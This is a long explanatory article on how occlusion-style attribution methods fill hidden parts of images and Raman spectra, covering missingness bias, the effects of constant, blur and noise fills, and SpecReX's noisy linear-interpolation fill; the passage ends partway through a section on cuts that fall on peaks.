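# Neutral perturbations for explaining classifiers: interpolation, noise and plausible null inputs

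## What does it mean to remove part of an input?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. The input may be a photograph, a medical scan or the spectrum of a chemical sample, and the classes may be breeds of dog, diagnoses or substances. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. People can seldom tell from those numbers why the network classified a particular photograph as "Pomeranian", so researchers have built methods that explain single predictions. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe attribution methods as identifying how much each feature of an input contributes to one prediction. These methods produce an attribution map, which gives a score for every part of the input.

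One common way to get such scores is to remove part of the input and measure how the prediction changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 existing methods that do this and traced the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which compares a case where something is present with an otherwise identical case where it is absent. But a classifier's input has no detachable parts, so something has to replace the removed part, and this fill can itself shift the prediction. A neutral fill would remove information without adding any, but it is hard to say what that requires.

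### Why every position needs a value

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a typical image classifier in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and outputs 1,000 probabilities, one per class. In between, each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the sums on.

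A neural network's arithmetic has no value that means "missing". If a user deletes some of the input numbers, the array no longer has the shape that the network requires. If the user replaces them with NaN, the code for an undefined value, it spreads through the sums that follow. Replacing them with zero doesn't remove them either, because zero is an ordinary number that may stand for black, average brightness or no signal, depending on the preprocessing.

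Covert and colleagues formalize prediction from part of an input as a function whose result depends only on the visible part. Two inputs that agree there must give the same result, whatever their hidden parts contain. An ordinary classifier is not such a function, but filling the hidden positions with fixed values makes it one. Blurring the hidden region, a popular alternative, does not meet the definition because the blurred patch still depends on the original content, and a large smooth object such as a mountain remains visible. One could also train a separate classifier for every combination of visible parts, but an input with only 20 parts has more than a million combinations.

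### Occlusion, step by step

Occlusion is the plainest of the removal methods. Choose a class c and note the classifier's score for it on the untouched input, f_c(x). Choose a region, replace the values there with the fill, and leave all the others as they were. Run the classifier again and subtract:

contribution of the region = f_c(x) − f_c(x filled)

If the difference is positive, the score fell when the region was removed, so the region counts as support for class c; if it is negative, the region counts against the class. The procedure repeats this for other regions until they cover the whole input. It doesn't change the classifier or need access to its internals. The score may be a probability or a logit, the raw number a network computes for each class before a final softmax step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

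A toy spectrum has four readings, 2, 5, 1 and 4. Its score for class c is 0.5 times the first reading, plus the second, minus the third, plus 0.25 times the fourth, which gives 1 + 5 − 1 + 1 = 6. The table gives the results of hiding one reading at a time by replacing it with 0 or with 3, the mean of the four readings.

| Hidden reading | Score with 0 in its place | Difference | Score with 3 in its place | Difference |
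|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (value 2) | 5 | 1 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| Second (value 5) | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Third (value 1) | 7 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth (value 4) | 5 | 1 | 5.75 | 0.25 |

For the same classifier and spectrum, replacing removed readings with zeros makes the second reading dominate and the third count slightly against the class, while replacing them with the mean makes the second and third support the class equally.

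For a classifier this simple, the difference for reading i is w_i × (x_i − r_i), where w_i is the weight on that reading, x_i its value and r_i the fill. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) derives the case of a zero fill, where occlusion reduces to weight times value. The third reading has a negative weight, so a higher value counts against class c. Replacing its original value of 1 with a fill of 3 therefore lowers the score, and the subtraction attributes that drop to the original reading.

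The procedure goes back to Zeiler and Fergus, who wanted to know whether their network found the object in a picture or relied on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across test images and recorded the output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and "tennis ball" became the most probable class. In a picture of a car, the output was most sensitive to the wheel, although lettering on the car produced the strongest response in one of the network's inner layers. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network localises objects. This is reasonable for these pictures, but the score could drop either because the face is hidden or because a grey square was added, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

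Others soon filled in the removed region differently. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues used a patch of random pixel values, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016).

### Which methods depend on a fill

Sliding occlusion uses the fill once per region, and three other well-known methods also need a fill. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), cuts an image into patches, hides many random combinations of them and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's scores, so nearly every image it uses contains some fill. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), adds features one at a time, records how each changes the prediction and averages the changes over all possible orders. These averages are known in game theory as Shapley values. Something must stand in for the features not yet added,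 and by definition SHAP averages over the values they are likely to take given the features already present. The common implementation, Kernel SHAP, instead draws those values from a background dataset without regard to what is present, and *RelShap* (2026) points out that the resulting combinations may be unlike any real data. Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts from a reference input made entirely of fill, moves in a straight line to the real input and adds up how sensitive the score is to each value along the way. Its contributions sum to f_c(x) − f_c(reference), which is the occlusion formula with the whole input as the hidden region.

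*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys these families and concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. It lists the usual references: all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training set, or a reference designed for the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the choice of reference along with the attribution map.

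### Fills that nobody chose

Current software provides a default fill value, so users don't have to choose one. Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, fills with zero unless the user supplies something else. Xplique's *Occlusion sensitivity* also defaults to 0.0, although the example in its documentation sets 0.5. MATLAB's *occlusionSensitivity* fills with the mean of the input in each colour channel, using a patch 20% of the input's size that moves in steps of 10%. The two fills in the table above are the Captum and MATLAB defaults.

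MONAI, a library for medical imaging, has a default fill called "gaussian", which multiplies the patch by a factor that is zero at the centre and rises smoothly towards the edge. The image therefore fades out in the middle of the patch and keeps its original values at the rim. Despite the name, the fill is neither noise nor blur. MONAI also returns the probability that remains after hiding the patch, whereas the other tools return the difference, so low values in MONAI's output mark the important places. Unlike the other tools, the image tool in the SHAP library has no default, so the user must choose a value, a blur or an inpainting method, which is an algorithm that fills a gap based on its surroundings.

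Replacing part of an image with zeros can produce different fills, depending on how the image was preprocessed. In an image with brightness values from 0 to 255, zero is black. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every input, so zero in their inputs represents the average colour, which is close to grey. That may be why Covert and colleagues list the grey square as a zero fill.

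One argument for replacing removed features with zero is that an all-zero input gives every class a score of exactly zero if the network has no bias terms and its layers map zero to zero. Scores often stay near zero in networks that do have bias terms. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the choice of zero "reasonable, although arbitrary" on these grounds. It also points out that any fixed replacement value has to be a legal input value, so a reading that happens to equal it looks the same as a missing one.

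Most papers on attribution use "baseline" for the reference value or reference input that represents absence, and Captum calls the setting that holds the fill "baselines". In spectroscopy, a baseline is the smooth, slowly varying curve under the peaks of a spectrum, and "baseline correction" means estimating that curve and subtracting it. The two senses are easy to confuse when explaining a classifier of spectra, because a "zero baseline" could be a row of zeros that replaces the data or a real spectrum after correction, with all its peaks intact. Using "fill" for the values that replace a hidden part and "background" for the smooth curve avoids this confusion.

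### Three things that "neutral" can mean

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) observes that many attribution methods assume hiding a feature is neutral. The paper studies missingness bias, the drift of predictions towards certain classes when parts of an input are hidden. But "neutral" may refer to any of three properties of a fill.

A "neutral" fill may mean one that carries no evidence for any class. Whether a fill is neutral in this sense depends on the task as much as on the fill's values. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes grey as the usual fill for photographs, then raises the case where the task is to detect grey boxes. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives a less contrived example, using recordings of pressure in the oesophagus. One sign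 of disease in these recordings is that the normal pressure waves are missing, so low values are the symptom. A fill of zeros comes close to reproducing this sign, and because it nearly equals the data, the term x_i − r_i is close to zero in the places that matter most.

People who call a fill neutral may mean that the filled input looks like real data. Training shapes a classifier's behaviour on inputs that resemble the training set. The classifier will still return scores for inputs unlike these, called out-of-distribution inputs, but there is little reason to trust those scores. A photograph with a grey square over the dog's face doesn't look like real data, even if grey is no evidence for or against a dog.

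They may instead mean that the classifier is left undecided. This is a property of the output, so anyone can measure it by running the classifier. Picard and colleagues ask that an image made only of fill get almost the same logit for every class. Geiger and colleagues define a weaker condition, "basic missingness", which requires a near-zero logit only for the class under study. This condition can hold even when the classifier is confident. With logits of 0, 0 and 5 for three classes, it holds for the first class, but the softmax gives the third a probability of almost 99%.

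Low scores do not show that an input is empty, either. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends checking that the reference has a near-zero score, but gives an example where this is not enough. A photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed alteration can score zero for "elephant" while still showing the microscope. An output-neutral fill, one chosen because the output on it favours no class, may be an input of this kind. Geiger and colleagues therefore also require the reference to be a plausible input and to stay close to the original.

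A realistic replacement for the removed part can still produce a misleading explanation, as an example from Picard and colleagues shows. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If we hide the dog and fill the gap with a generative model, a program that produces realistic images, the model paints snow. The new picture could pass for a photograph, but it contains more evidence for "husky" than before, so the score may rise and the dog may appear to count against its own class. If we hide the snow instead, the model paints snow again and the score hardly changes, so the snow appears unimportant even though it alone decides the prediction.

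Picard and colleagues tested eleven common fills on image classifiers, including zeros, averages, noise and shuffled pixels. No fill both removed the information and kept the images close to the classifier's training data, and the fills that removed more information also produced images less like that data. Unlike most photographs, a spectrum has many empty stretches that a fill can imitate, because the instrument records only background and noise between peaks. SpecReX, a 2025 tool for explaining classifiers of Raman spectra (records of how a sample scatters laser light), imitates these stretches with a slightly noisy line.

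## Why do black, grey and zero fills mislead a classifier?

Black, grey and zero fills all replace a region with one constant value. The patch looks blank to a person, but it can change a classifier's output in three ways. Its colour may be typical of some class. Its border adds an edge to the image. When a method hides many parts at once, the patches can also form a pattern that pushes predictions towards a few classes, whatever the photographs contain. Choosing a better colour does little to reduce the effect of this pattern.

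### The colour of the patch

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of hiding part of a picture under a green patch. The green may count as evidence for grass and so raise the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". Their example is hypothetical, but later work found real cases.

In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) took photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes, and masked the main object along its exact outline. They tested whether the image classifier ResNet-50 could still identify the object from its surroundings. When the mask was black, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse. A black patch shaped like a grouse looks like a black grouse, so the colour and outline probably caused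 the error together.

A fill can lower the correct class's probability without lowering its logit. Suppose that, with the bird hidden, the surroundings give "prairie grouse" a logit of 3 and "black grouse" a logit of 1. If these are the only two classes, the softmax gives "prairie grouse" a probability of 88%. If the black fill then adds 3 to the "black grouse" logit, the probability of "prairie grouse" falls to 27%, although its own logit hasn't changed. Occlusion measured on probabilities would attribute that whole drop to hiding the bird, while occlusion measured on the "prairie grouse" logit would miss the fill's effect.

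Constant fills can also make accuracy drop too little, so that an important object seems hardly to matter. Obelisks are usually grey and sunglasses are often black, so a grey or black fill resembles the object it replaces. For these classes, Balasubramanian and Feizi found that accuracy fell much less under constant fills than under their own method, which keeps the hidden region out of the network's computation. The outline of the filled region helps the classifier here too.

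A grey fill can mislead a classifier because elephants, roads and obelisks are roughly that colour. Grey still seems the safest constant because it is close to the average of all photographs. The ImageNet average is 124 for red, 116 for green and 104 for blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) include this colour among their fills in *Hide and Seek*. They describe it as information-free under the preprocessing that their image encoder expects, but that is true only in the sense that the preprocessing turns it into zeros.

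### The border of the patch

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which means it slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at every position. Many filters in the early layers respond to sudden changes in brightness. The simplest subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. On a row of six pixels of brightness 100, it returns only zeros. If we black out the middle two, the row becomes 100, 100, 0, 0, 100, 100 and the filter returns 0, −100, 0, 100, 0. A fill of 90 would give −10 and 10 in the same places. A fill adds no edge only if it matches the brightness of the pixels around it, and no single constant can do that all the way round if those pixels vary. Zeros in a raw Raman spectrum create the same kind of sudden drop, because the background usually lies well above zero.

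Balasubramanian and Feizi looked for this effect inside ResNet-50. They masked a square in the middle of a dog photograph and plotted the network's internal values after its first block of layers. Greying out the square left artefacts along its border, and setting the values inside the square to zero at every layer produced a bright line along the top edge. They suggest that the abrupt transition triggers edge-sensitive filters. When they instead filled the cells next to the border with the average of their visible neighbours, the line disappeared. A single image is weak evidence, but they also report that padding with neighbouring values worked much better than padding with zeros across their tests.

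Borders cause more trouble when a program chooses the shape of the mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used a program to search for the smallest mask that would sharply lower a classifier's score. In one photograph, the mask should have deleted a pole. With a constant fill, the program instead drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky, which lowered the score just as well. In another, the program combined several fills and added swirls along the rim of a cup. Dabkowski and Gal produced a mask so faint that a person can barely see its effect, yet the classifier no longer recognised a tabby cat.

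Both pairs of researchers therefore penalise ragged masks. Fong and Vedaldi also build the mask from a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells, enlarge it smoothly and shift it at random by a few pixels during the search, so that the resulting mask cannot depend on one exact border. A square that slides along a fixed path is not adjusted to exploit the network, so its border is probably a smaller problem.

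There is also evidence that plain grey patches disturb a classifier less than real textures do. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) trained a classifier on unobstructed photographs of 196 types of car, then covered parts of the test images with irregular patches filled with either uniform grey or cut-outs of real foliage, smoke or rubble. The real textures lowered accuracy more than grey did, with foliage and rubble doing the most damage. Maps of the network's attention stayed on the visible parts of the car when the patch was grey, but often moved to the patch when it was foliage or rubble.

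Accuracy fell under grey too, and we cannot tell from the experiment how much of that drop came from the grey and how much from losing the car beneath it. But the result is evidence against the idea that a fill won't mislead a classifier if its pixels come from real photographs. The classifier was also a vision transformer, a type of network that stays unusually accurate when parts of an image are missing.

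### Many hidden parts at once

LIME and similar methods hide dozens of regions in the same picture. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how this affects predictions and coined the term "missingness bias". They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, then removed more and more squares, either in random order, most important first, or least important first.

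Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size (22 million). A vision transformer cuts the picture into squares and converts each one into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the researchers could delete the tokens of hidden squares instead of filling those squares in. ResNet-50 needs a complete picture, so for that model they blacked the squares out.

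ResNet-50's predictions concentrated on a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", when half of each picture was blacked out at random. It classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were blacked out. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, the predictions were largely unrelated in meaning to the original ones, which Jain and colleagues measured by distance in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Predictions also changed quickly when the least important squares were blacked out first, so the loss of useful content cannot be the main reason for the changes. ViT-S usually kept its prediction or moved to a related class.

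"Crossword" probably comes up because black squares scattered over a regular grid look like one. Balasubramanian and Feizi's results support this reading. They hid growing shares of each picture, from none of it to all of it, and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over that range. They did this with the same 16-pixel squares and with a roughly equal number of irregular segments that follow the contours of the image.

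| Parts hidden, and in what order | Average accuracy, black fill | Average accuracy, grey fill |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, at random | 0.181 | 0.240 |
| Squares, most important first | 0.340 | 0.374 |
| Irregular segments, at random | 0.395 | 0.463 |
| Irregular segments, most important first | 0.124 | 0.137 |

With irregular segments, hiding the important parts first does the most damage, as expected. With squares, hiding random ones does more damage than hiding important ones. Important squares tend to lie next to each other and merge into one blob, whereas random squares form a grid. Grey does better than black in every row but shows the same reversal.

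In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, the two networks differed in both design and treatment, since ResNet-50 received black squares and ViT-S received none. In an additional test, they blacked out squares for ViT-S too. It still showed far less bias than ResNet-50, and deleting the tokens instead reduced the bias further. So the type of network accounts for much of the difference, and the absence of black squares for some of it. Three other convolutional designs, and a ResNet-50 hardened against deliberately misleading inputs, gave similar results to the standard ResNet-50. Very large squares reduced the bias but did not remove it.

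*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast on a handful of masked pictures, and suggests that a convolutional network learns to associate the masking pattern with certain predictions. A network trained on pictures without masks can hardly have learned that association. More likely, it learned what crosswords look like, and the masked picture resembles one. This explanation fits another result from Jain and colleagues, who found that most of the instability disappeared when they retrained ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the squares blacked out.

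Colour fills made LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, made by switching red, green and blue fully on or off, and compared the squares it ranked highest for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the rankings agreed barely more than random ones. Hiding the top-ranked squares also flipped its predictions about as fast as hiding squares ranked for a different network or at random. ViT-S necessarily gave identical rankings for every colour, because the hidden squares' tokens were deleted and the colour never entered the computation.

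### Putting a number on the drift

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* defines missingness bias as a single number. Run the classifier on a set of clean inputs and record what share of the predictions goes to each class. Call the share for class k p_k. Then hide each feature at random with some fixed probability, run the classifier again and call the new shares q_k. The missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the second set of shares from the first:

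missingness bias = Σ q_k × ln(q_k / p_k)

The sum runs over all classes. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. The result is zero if the shares have not changed and grows the more they change.

Suppose a classifier of brain scans predicts "healthy" for half of the clean scans and "tumour" for the other half, and that with filled scans the split becomes 80 to 20. The calculation is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats.

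Swapping the two sets of shares changes the result to about 0.22. The measure also becomes infinite if the classifier predicts a class on filled inputs that it never predicted on clean ones, which can easily happen with 1,000 classes and a small test set.

Instead of using this formula, Jain and colleagues reported the entropy of the predictions, −Σ q_k × ln q_k, which is high when the predictions spread over many classes and low when they concentrate on a few. If the clean predictions spread evenly over K classes, every p_k is 1/K and the divergence equals ln K minus the entropy. In the example, ln 2 is 0.693 and the entropy of an 80/20 split is 0.500, so the divergence is again 0.19. With 1,000 classes and a complete collapse onto "crossword puzzle", the bias would reach ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats.

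A fill can be harmful even when the bias value is low. If it changed every "healthy" prediction to "tumour" and every "tumour" to "healthy", a 50/50 split would stay the same and the bias would be zero, so Jain and colleagues also counted flipped predictions. A high value doesn't always mean that the fill is the problem, because hiding a tumour removes the evidence for it and makes "healthy" a reasonable answer. The shift can be attributed to the fill only when the evidence is still visible, as in the scans in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* where the prediction changed to "healthy" although the tumour was not hidden.

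### Blur and random noise

Fong and Vedaldi wanted altered images to resemble something a camera might produce. They had no model of how photographs arise, so they considered three substitutes. Each uses a mask m that is 1 where the picture stays unchanged and 0 where it is removed. A constant fill changes each pixel from its original value x to m × x + (1 − m) × μ, where μ is an average colour. A noise fill replaces μ with an independent random number for each pixel. The third option blurs the picture where m is 0. Fong and Vedaldi used blur for most of their work because constant and noise fills more easily produced artefacts through sharp contrasts.

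Blur softens the border and adds no foreign colour, but it removes only fine detail. Fong and Vedaldi used a Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours, giving distant ones less weight. If σ is the width of the blur, a pattern that repeats every λ pixels keeps a fraction exp(−2π²σ²/λ²) of its contrast. At their maximum σ of 10 pixels, a texture that repeats every 20 pixels keeps less than 1%, but a slow change from light to dark and back over 100 pixels keeps 82%. This is why a mountain stays visible under blur. Dabkowski and Gal give seashores as another example.

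Jain and colleagues tried the same σ and found that a person could still roughly guess the class of a completely blurred picture. ResNet-50 showed less missingness bias with blur than with constant fills. Some of that improvement may come from the evidence that blur leaves in place, since a fill that removed nothing would have no missingness bias. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if a classifier tolerates blur, its output will hardly change when a region is blurred, so a region it relies on heavily will look unimportant in the explanation.

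Dabkowski and Gal's other proposal was a randomly chosen colour with added noise. They were training a second network to draw masks, and to keep it from adapting to any one fill, they used blur half the time and a newly drawn noisy colour the other half. This makes the fill harder for a mask to exploit, and the effects of particular colours should partly cancel over many draws. But each picture filled with noisy colour still contains a coloured patch, with a texture like television static that few photographs have. When Jain and colleagues gave every hidden pixel its own random colour, the results for ResNet-50 closely matched those with a black fill.

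A noise fill can also be nearly black, depending on how the noise is generated. Tokas and colleagues draw their noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a spread of 20 on the scale from 0 to 255, and clip it to the permitted range. Half of the draws are negative and become 0, so the average brightness is 8 or less. They also offer a version that blurs this noise, which evens out the speckle and leaves an almost uniform dark patch, much like the black fill it was meant to improve on.

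Nine years after Fong and Vedaldi, Tokas and colleagues try up to seven fills on each picture: black, white, the ImageNet average, blur, noise, blurred noise and a shift of every colour to its complement. A separate model that links pictures to text then selects the fill that best removes the concept under study, such as "smiling". This tests only how well a fill removes the concept, not what it adds, so the chosen fill could still push the classifier under study towards some other class. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, found that even "arguably neutral" fills changed both the attribution maps and the scores that researchers use to judge them.

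### Sensible answers from mostly empty pictures

One large experiment seems to point the other way. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) looked for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a classifier's original answer when all other pixels are set to zero. They used ReX, an image tool related to SpecReX. ReX divides a picture into four parts, sets every combination of them to zero and records which combinations keep the original class. It then splits the useful parts further and repeats the procedure from different starting divisions, 20 times by default. ReX uses the results to rank the pixels, then adds them in that order to an all-zero picture until the original class comes out on top.

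Kelly and colleagues ran this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and 15 classifiers from five families of convolutional networks and transformers. The average set covered between about 5% and 25% of the picture, depending on the classifier. They acknowledge that almost every picture ReX produces along the way is out-of-distribution, but they take the classifiers' still "sane" responses as evidence that the classifiers can cope with this kind of input. They also cite earlier work in which the pixels ReX selects nearly always lie inside or overlap the object that a person would outline.

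This is good evidence that an out-of-distribution picture can still produce a meaningful prediction. If zeros always drove the output towards "crossword puzzle", no small set of pixels could restore "peacock". This seems to conflict with ResNet-50 becoming unreliable when a quarter of a picture is black, but the two experiments differ. Jain and colleagues hid squares at random, whereas ReX searches for arrangements that work and discards the others. Kelly and colleagues also inserted their zeros after preprocessing, so their fill was usually grey rather than black. Some of their classifiers may also have been trained on pictures with similar patches. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained with grey patches tolerated grey far better than the ordinary version, and two of the three ResNets in Kelly and colleagues' study appear to come from the same family of training recipes.

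Zero is still not a neutral fill. The selected pixels are sufficient only against a background of zeros, and Kelly and colleagues say that the classifier's confidence in them is sometimes very low. With 1,000 classes, a class can in principle come first with a probability only slightly above 0.1%. The zeros may also contribute to the classification. If a grey background already favours "obelisk", a few pixels of stone will be enough, and the small set will wrongly suggest that the classifier needs little evidence. The size of the set therefore depends on how the classifier responds to the fill as well as on where it finds its evidence. Kelly and colleagues similarly suggest that the Inception networks may have needed the largest sets because they handle zero-filled pictures less well, and that another fill might suit them better.

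## How does interpolation with a little noise make a blank stretch of spectrum?

Black, grey and zero are values that someone picks before seeing the input. In a spectrum, the replacement for a hidden stretch can instead be based on the readings on either side, which often indicate what an empty stretch would look like there. Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *SpecReX*, join those readings with a straight line and add a little random noise. They call the result a "plausible null region", meaning one with no sign of any chemical and no artefact from the hiding. Whether this works depends on where the line starts and ends, how the background curves and how noisy the instrument is.

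### What a Raman spectrum contains

To record a Raman spectrum, an instrument shines a laser of a single colour on a sample and collects the scattered light. Most of the light comes back with its energy unchanged. *Artifacts and Anomalies in Raman Spectroscopy* (Vulchi, Morgunov and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about one photon in a million gains or loses energy by interacting with a vibrating molecule. The spectrum plots the number of photons against this change in energy, which is called the Raman shift and measured in cm⁻¹. Each kind of vibration shifts the energy by its own amount, so a chemical appears as a set of peaks, or bands, at known positions.

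The peaks sit on a background that comes largely from fluorescence, in which molecules absorb the laser light and give off light of a longer wavelength. Fluorescence can be more than a million times as strong as the Raman signal, but it changes slowly along the spectrum. Brandt, Mattsson and Hassellöv (2021) point out in *Deep Learning for Reconstructing Low-Quality FTIR and Raman Spectra* that fluorescence is much broader than a typical Raman band, while the spikes that cosmic rays leave in the detector are narrower. A stretch of spectrum is therefore empty if it has no bump about as wide as a Raman band.

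An empty stretch of spectrum still contains noise. Most Raman instruments record light with a charge-coupled device (CCD), a grid of pixels that collect electric charge in proportion to the light they receive. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that receives N photons on average varies from one measurement to the next with a standard deviation of √N. This variation, called shot noise, is 10 counts at an average of 100 counts and 100 counts at an average of 10,000. Bowie, Chase and colleagues, in *Anomalies and Artifacts in Raman Spectroscopy*, demonstrated it with Kapton, a plastic that fluoresces strongly. They recorded two spectra in succession and subtracted one from the other, and the remaining noise depended strongly on the signal at each pixel.

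### Do zeros look like a saturated detector?

Blake and colleagues reject zeros as a fill because they take zeros in a Raman spectrum to indicate a saturated region of the CCD, where pixels have received more light than they can register. They cite no source for this, and a saturated pixel normally gives a high reading. A manual from the spectrometer maker Ocean Optics describes saturation as an intensity above 4,000 counts. IM Publications' *Spectra saturation or detector saturation*, a forum post on near-infrared instruments, explains that the electronics that convert the signal into a number have a maximum output, so the reading stays at that maximum however strong the light becomes.

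Saturation can also split a Raman band in two. *Raman-based PAT for multi-attribute monitoring during VLP recovery by dual-stage CFF* (2025) describes a process involving ammonium sulfate, a salt with a strong band at 980 cm⁻¹. When the exposure time went up from 175 to 1,250 milliseconds, the band saturated the detector and split, with a dip where the maximum should have been. The split grew more pronounced as the salt concentration rose. The paper contrasts this with earlier reports of whole bands disappearing because the background had risen to the detector's limit.

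So saturation can leave a dip or a flat stretch in a spectrum, but neither is a run of zeros. Later processing might still produce zeros. Some instrument software may write a zero for a pixel marked invalid, and background subtraction could wrongly treat a flat stretch at the detector's limit as background and reduce it to about zero. Blake and colleagues may have had a case like this in mind, but it isn't a general property of Raman detectors.

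A classifier's training data may contain no saturated spectra. In *Deep Learning Applied to Raman Spectroscopy for the Detection of Microsatellite Instability*, Blake, Gaifulina and colleagues (2023) checked each spectrum of bowel tissue as they recorded it and, if it was saturated, discarded it and measured again elsewhere on the sample. *Label-Free SERS Sensors for Real-Time Monitoring of Tyrosine Phosphorylation* also describes removing saturated spectra before the analysis. A classifier trained on data like these could not have learned to associate saturation with a disease.

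A simpler objection to zeros is that they create a sudden drop in raw counts. On a background of 100 counts, the drop is twice the height of a 50-count peak and unlike anything in the training data. Preprocessing can change the effect of a zero. In the tissue study, the researchers shifted and rescaled each spectrum to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a zero stands for that spectrum's average intensity. This average is usually higher than the valleys and lower than the peaks, so filling a valley with zeros would create a bump.

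### How SpecReX searches a spectrum

SpecReX adapts ReX, which Kelly and colleagues used to search photographs for small sets of pixels that preserve a classification. Like other occlusion methods, SpecReX needs only the classifier's output. It cuts the spectrum at random positions and makes altered copies, or "mutants". Each mutant keeps the original readings in one stretch and has the fill everywhere else. The classifier then labels all the mutants.

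Suppose a spectrum runs from 0 to 1,000 cm⁻¹, a peak at 250 decides the class, and the random cuts fall at 180, 420 and 760. SpecReX makes four mutants, which keep 0–180, 180–420, 420–760 and 760–1,000 respectively. Only the mutant that keeps 180–420 should retain the original class. SpecReX then cuts this stretch at random, leaves the fill outside it in place, and repeats the test on the smaller pieces. If several mutants retain the class, the search continues with the one that keeps the shortest stretch. The search stops when it reaches a set depth, when no mutant retains the class, or when the pieces become too small.

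Repeated searches with new random cuts build up a map of "responsibility", a score between 0 and 1 for each position. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's work on causation defines the responsibility of a part as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing this part alters the outcome. If the class depends on one peak, hiding that peak changes the class, so k is 0 and the responsibility is 1. If either of two peaks is enough, hiding one has no effect until the other is hidden too, so k is 1 and each peak has a responsibility of 1/2. An exact calculation would require checking a huge number of combinations, so ReX and SpecReX approximate responsibility from the mutants that retain the class.

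The fill matters at every step of this search, because SpecReX decides where to look next by checking which mutants keep their class. A bad fill can therefore send the search into the wrong half of the spectrum, whereas in sliding occlusion it distorts the score of one region at a time.

### The straight line as a formula

Let a and b be the positions of the two endpoints of the hidden stretch, and x_a and x_b the readings there. The fill at a position i between them is

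fill_i = x_a + (i − a)/(b − a) × (x_b − x_a) + e_i

The first two terms give the straight line. The last, e_i, is a random number drawn separately for each position from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the readings are 100 at position 200 and 106 at position 260, the line passes through 103 at position 230, and the noise moves the filled value slightly above or below 103. Blake and colleagues describe the noise as small but give no value for σ.

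The line meets the visible readings at both ends, so it doesn't create a sudden step like the edge of a black square in a photograph. It also follows the local level of the background, which no single constant can do. If the endpoints count as visible, the fill depends only on the visible readings and random noise, so unlike blur, it cannot carry over detail from the hidden stretch.

Spectroscopists already use straight lines in similar ways. Renishaw's *Cosmic ray removal* describes a "zap" function that replaces a cosmic-ray spike with a single line. These spikes are often only one or two pixels wide, and almost any background is nearly straight over that distance. Spectroscopists also draw sloping lines under whole bands to measure their intensity. *Rapid in vivo lipid/carbohydrate quantification of single microalgal cell* uses this approach and notes that it can produce negative intensities,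 for example when what looks like a sloping background is actually the shoulder of another peak. An occlusion method hides much longer stretches than a zap function, so it has this problem more often.

### What happens when a cut falls on a peak

Take a peak that is 50 counts high with a standard deviation of 10 cm⁻¹, on a flat background of 100 counts, with one reading per cm⁻¹. At a distance d from its centre, the peak rises above the background by

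50 × exp(−d² / 200)

If we ignore noise and cut at the same distance on either side, both endpoints are equally high and the line between them is flat.

| Distance of the cuts from the centre | Height of the line above the background | Share of the peak's area still present |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm⁻¹ | 30.3 counts | 80% |
| 20 cm⁻¹ | 6.8 counts | 26% |
| 30 cm⁻¹ | 0.6 counts | 3% |

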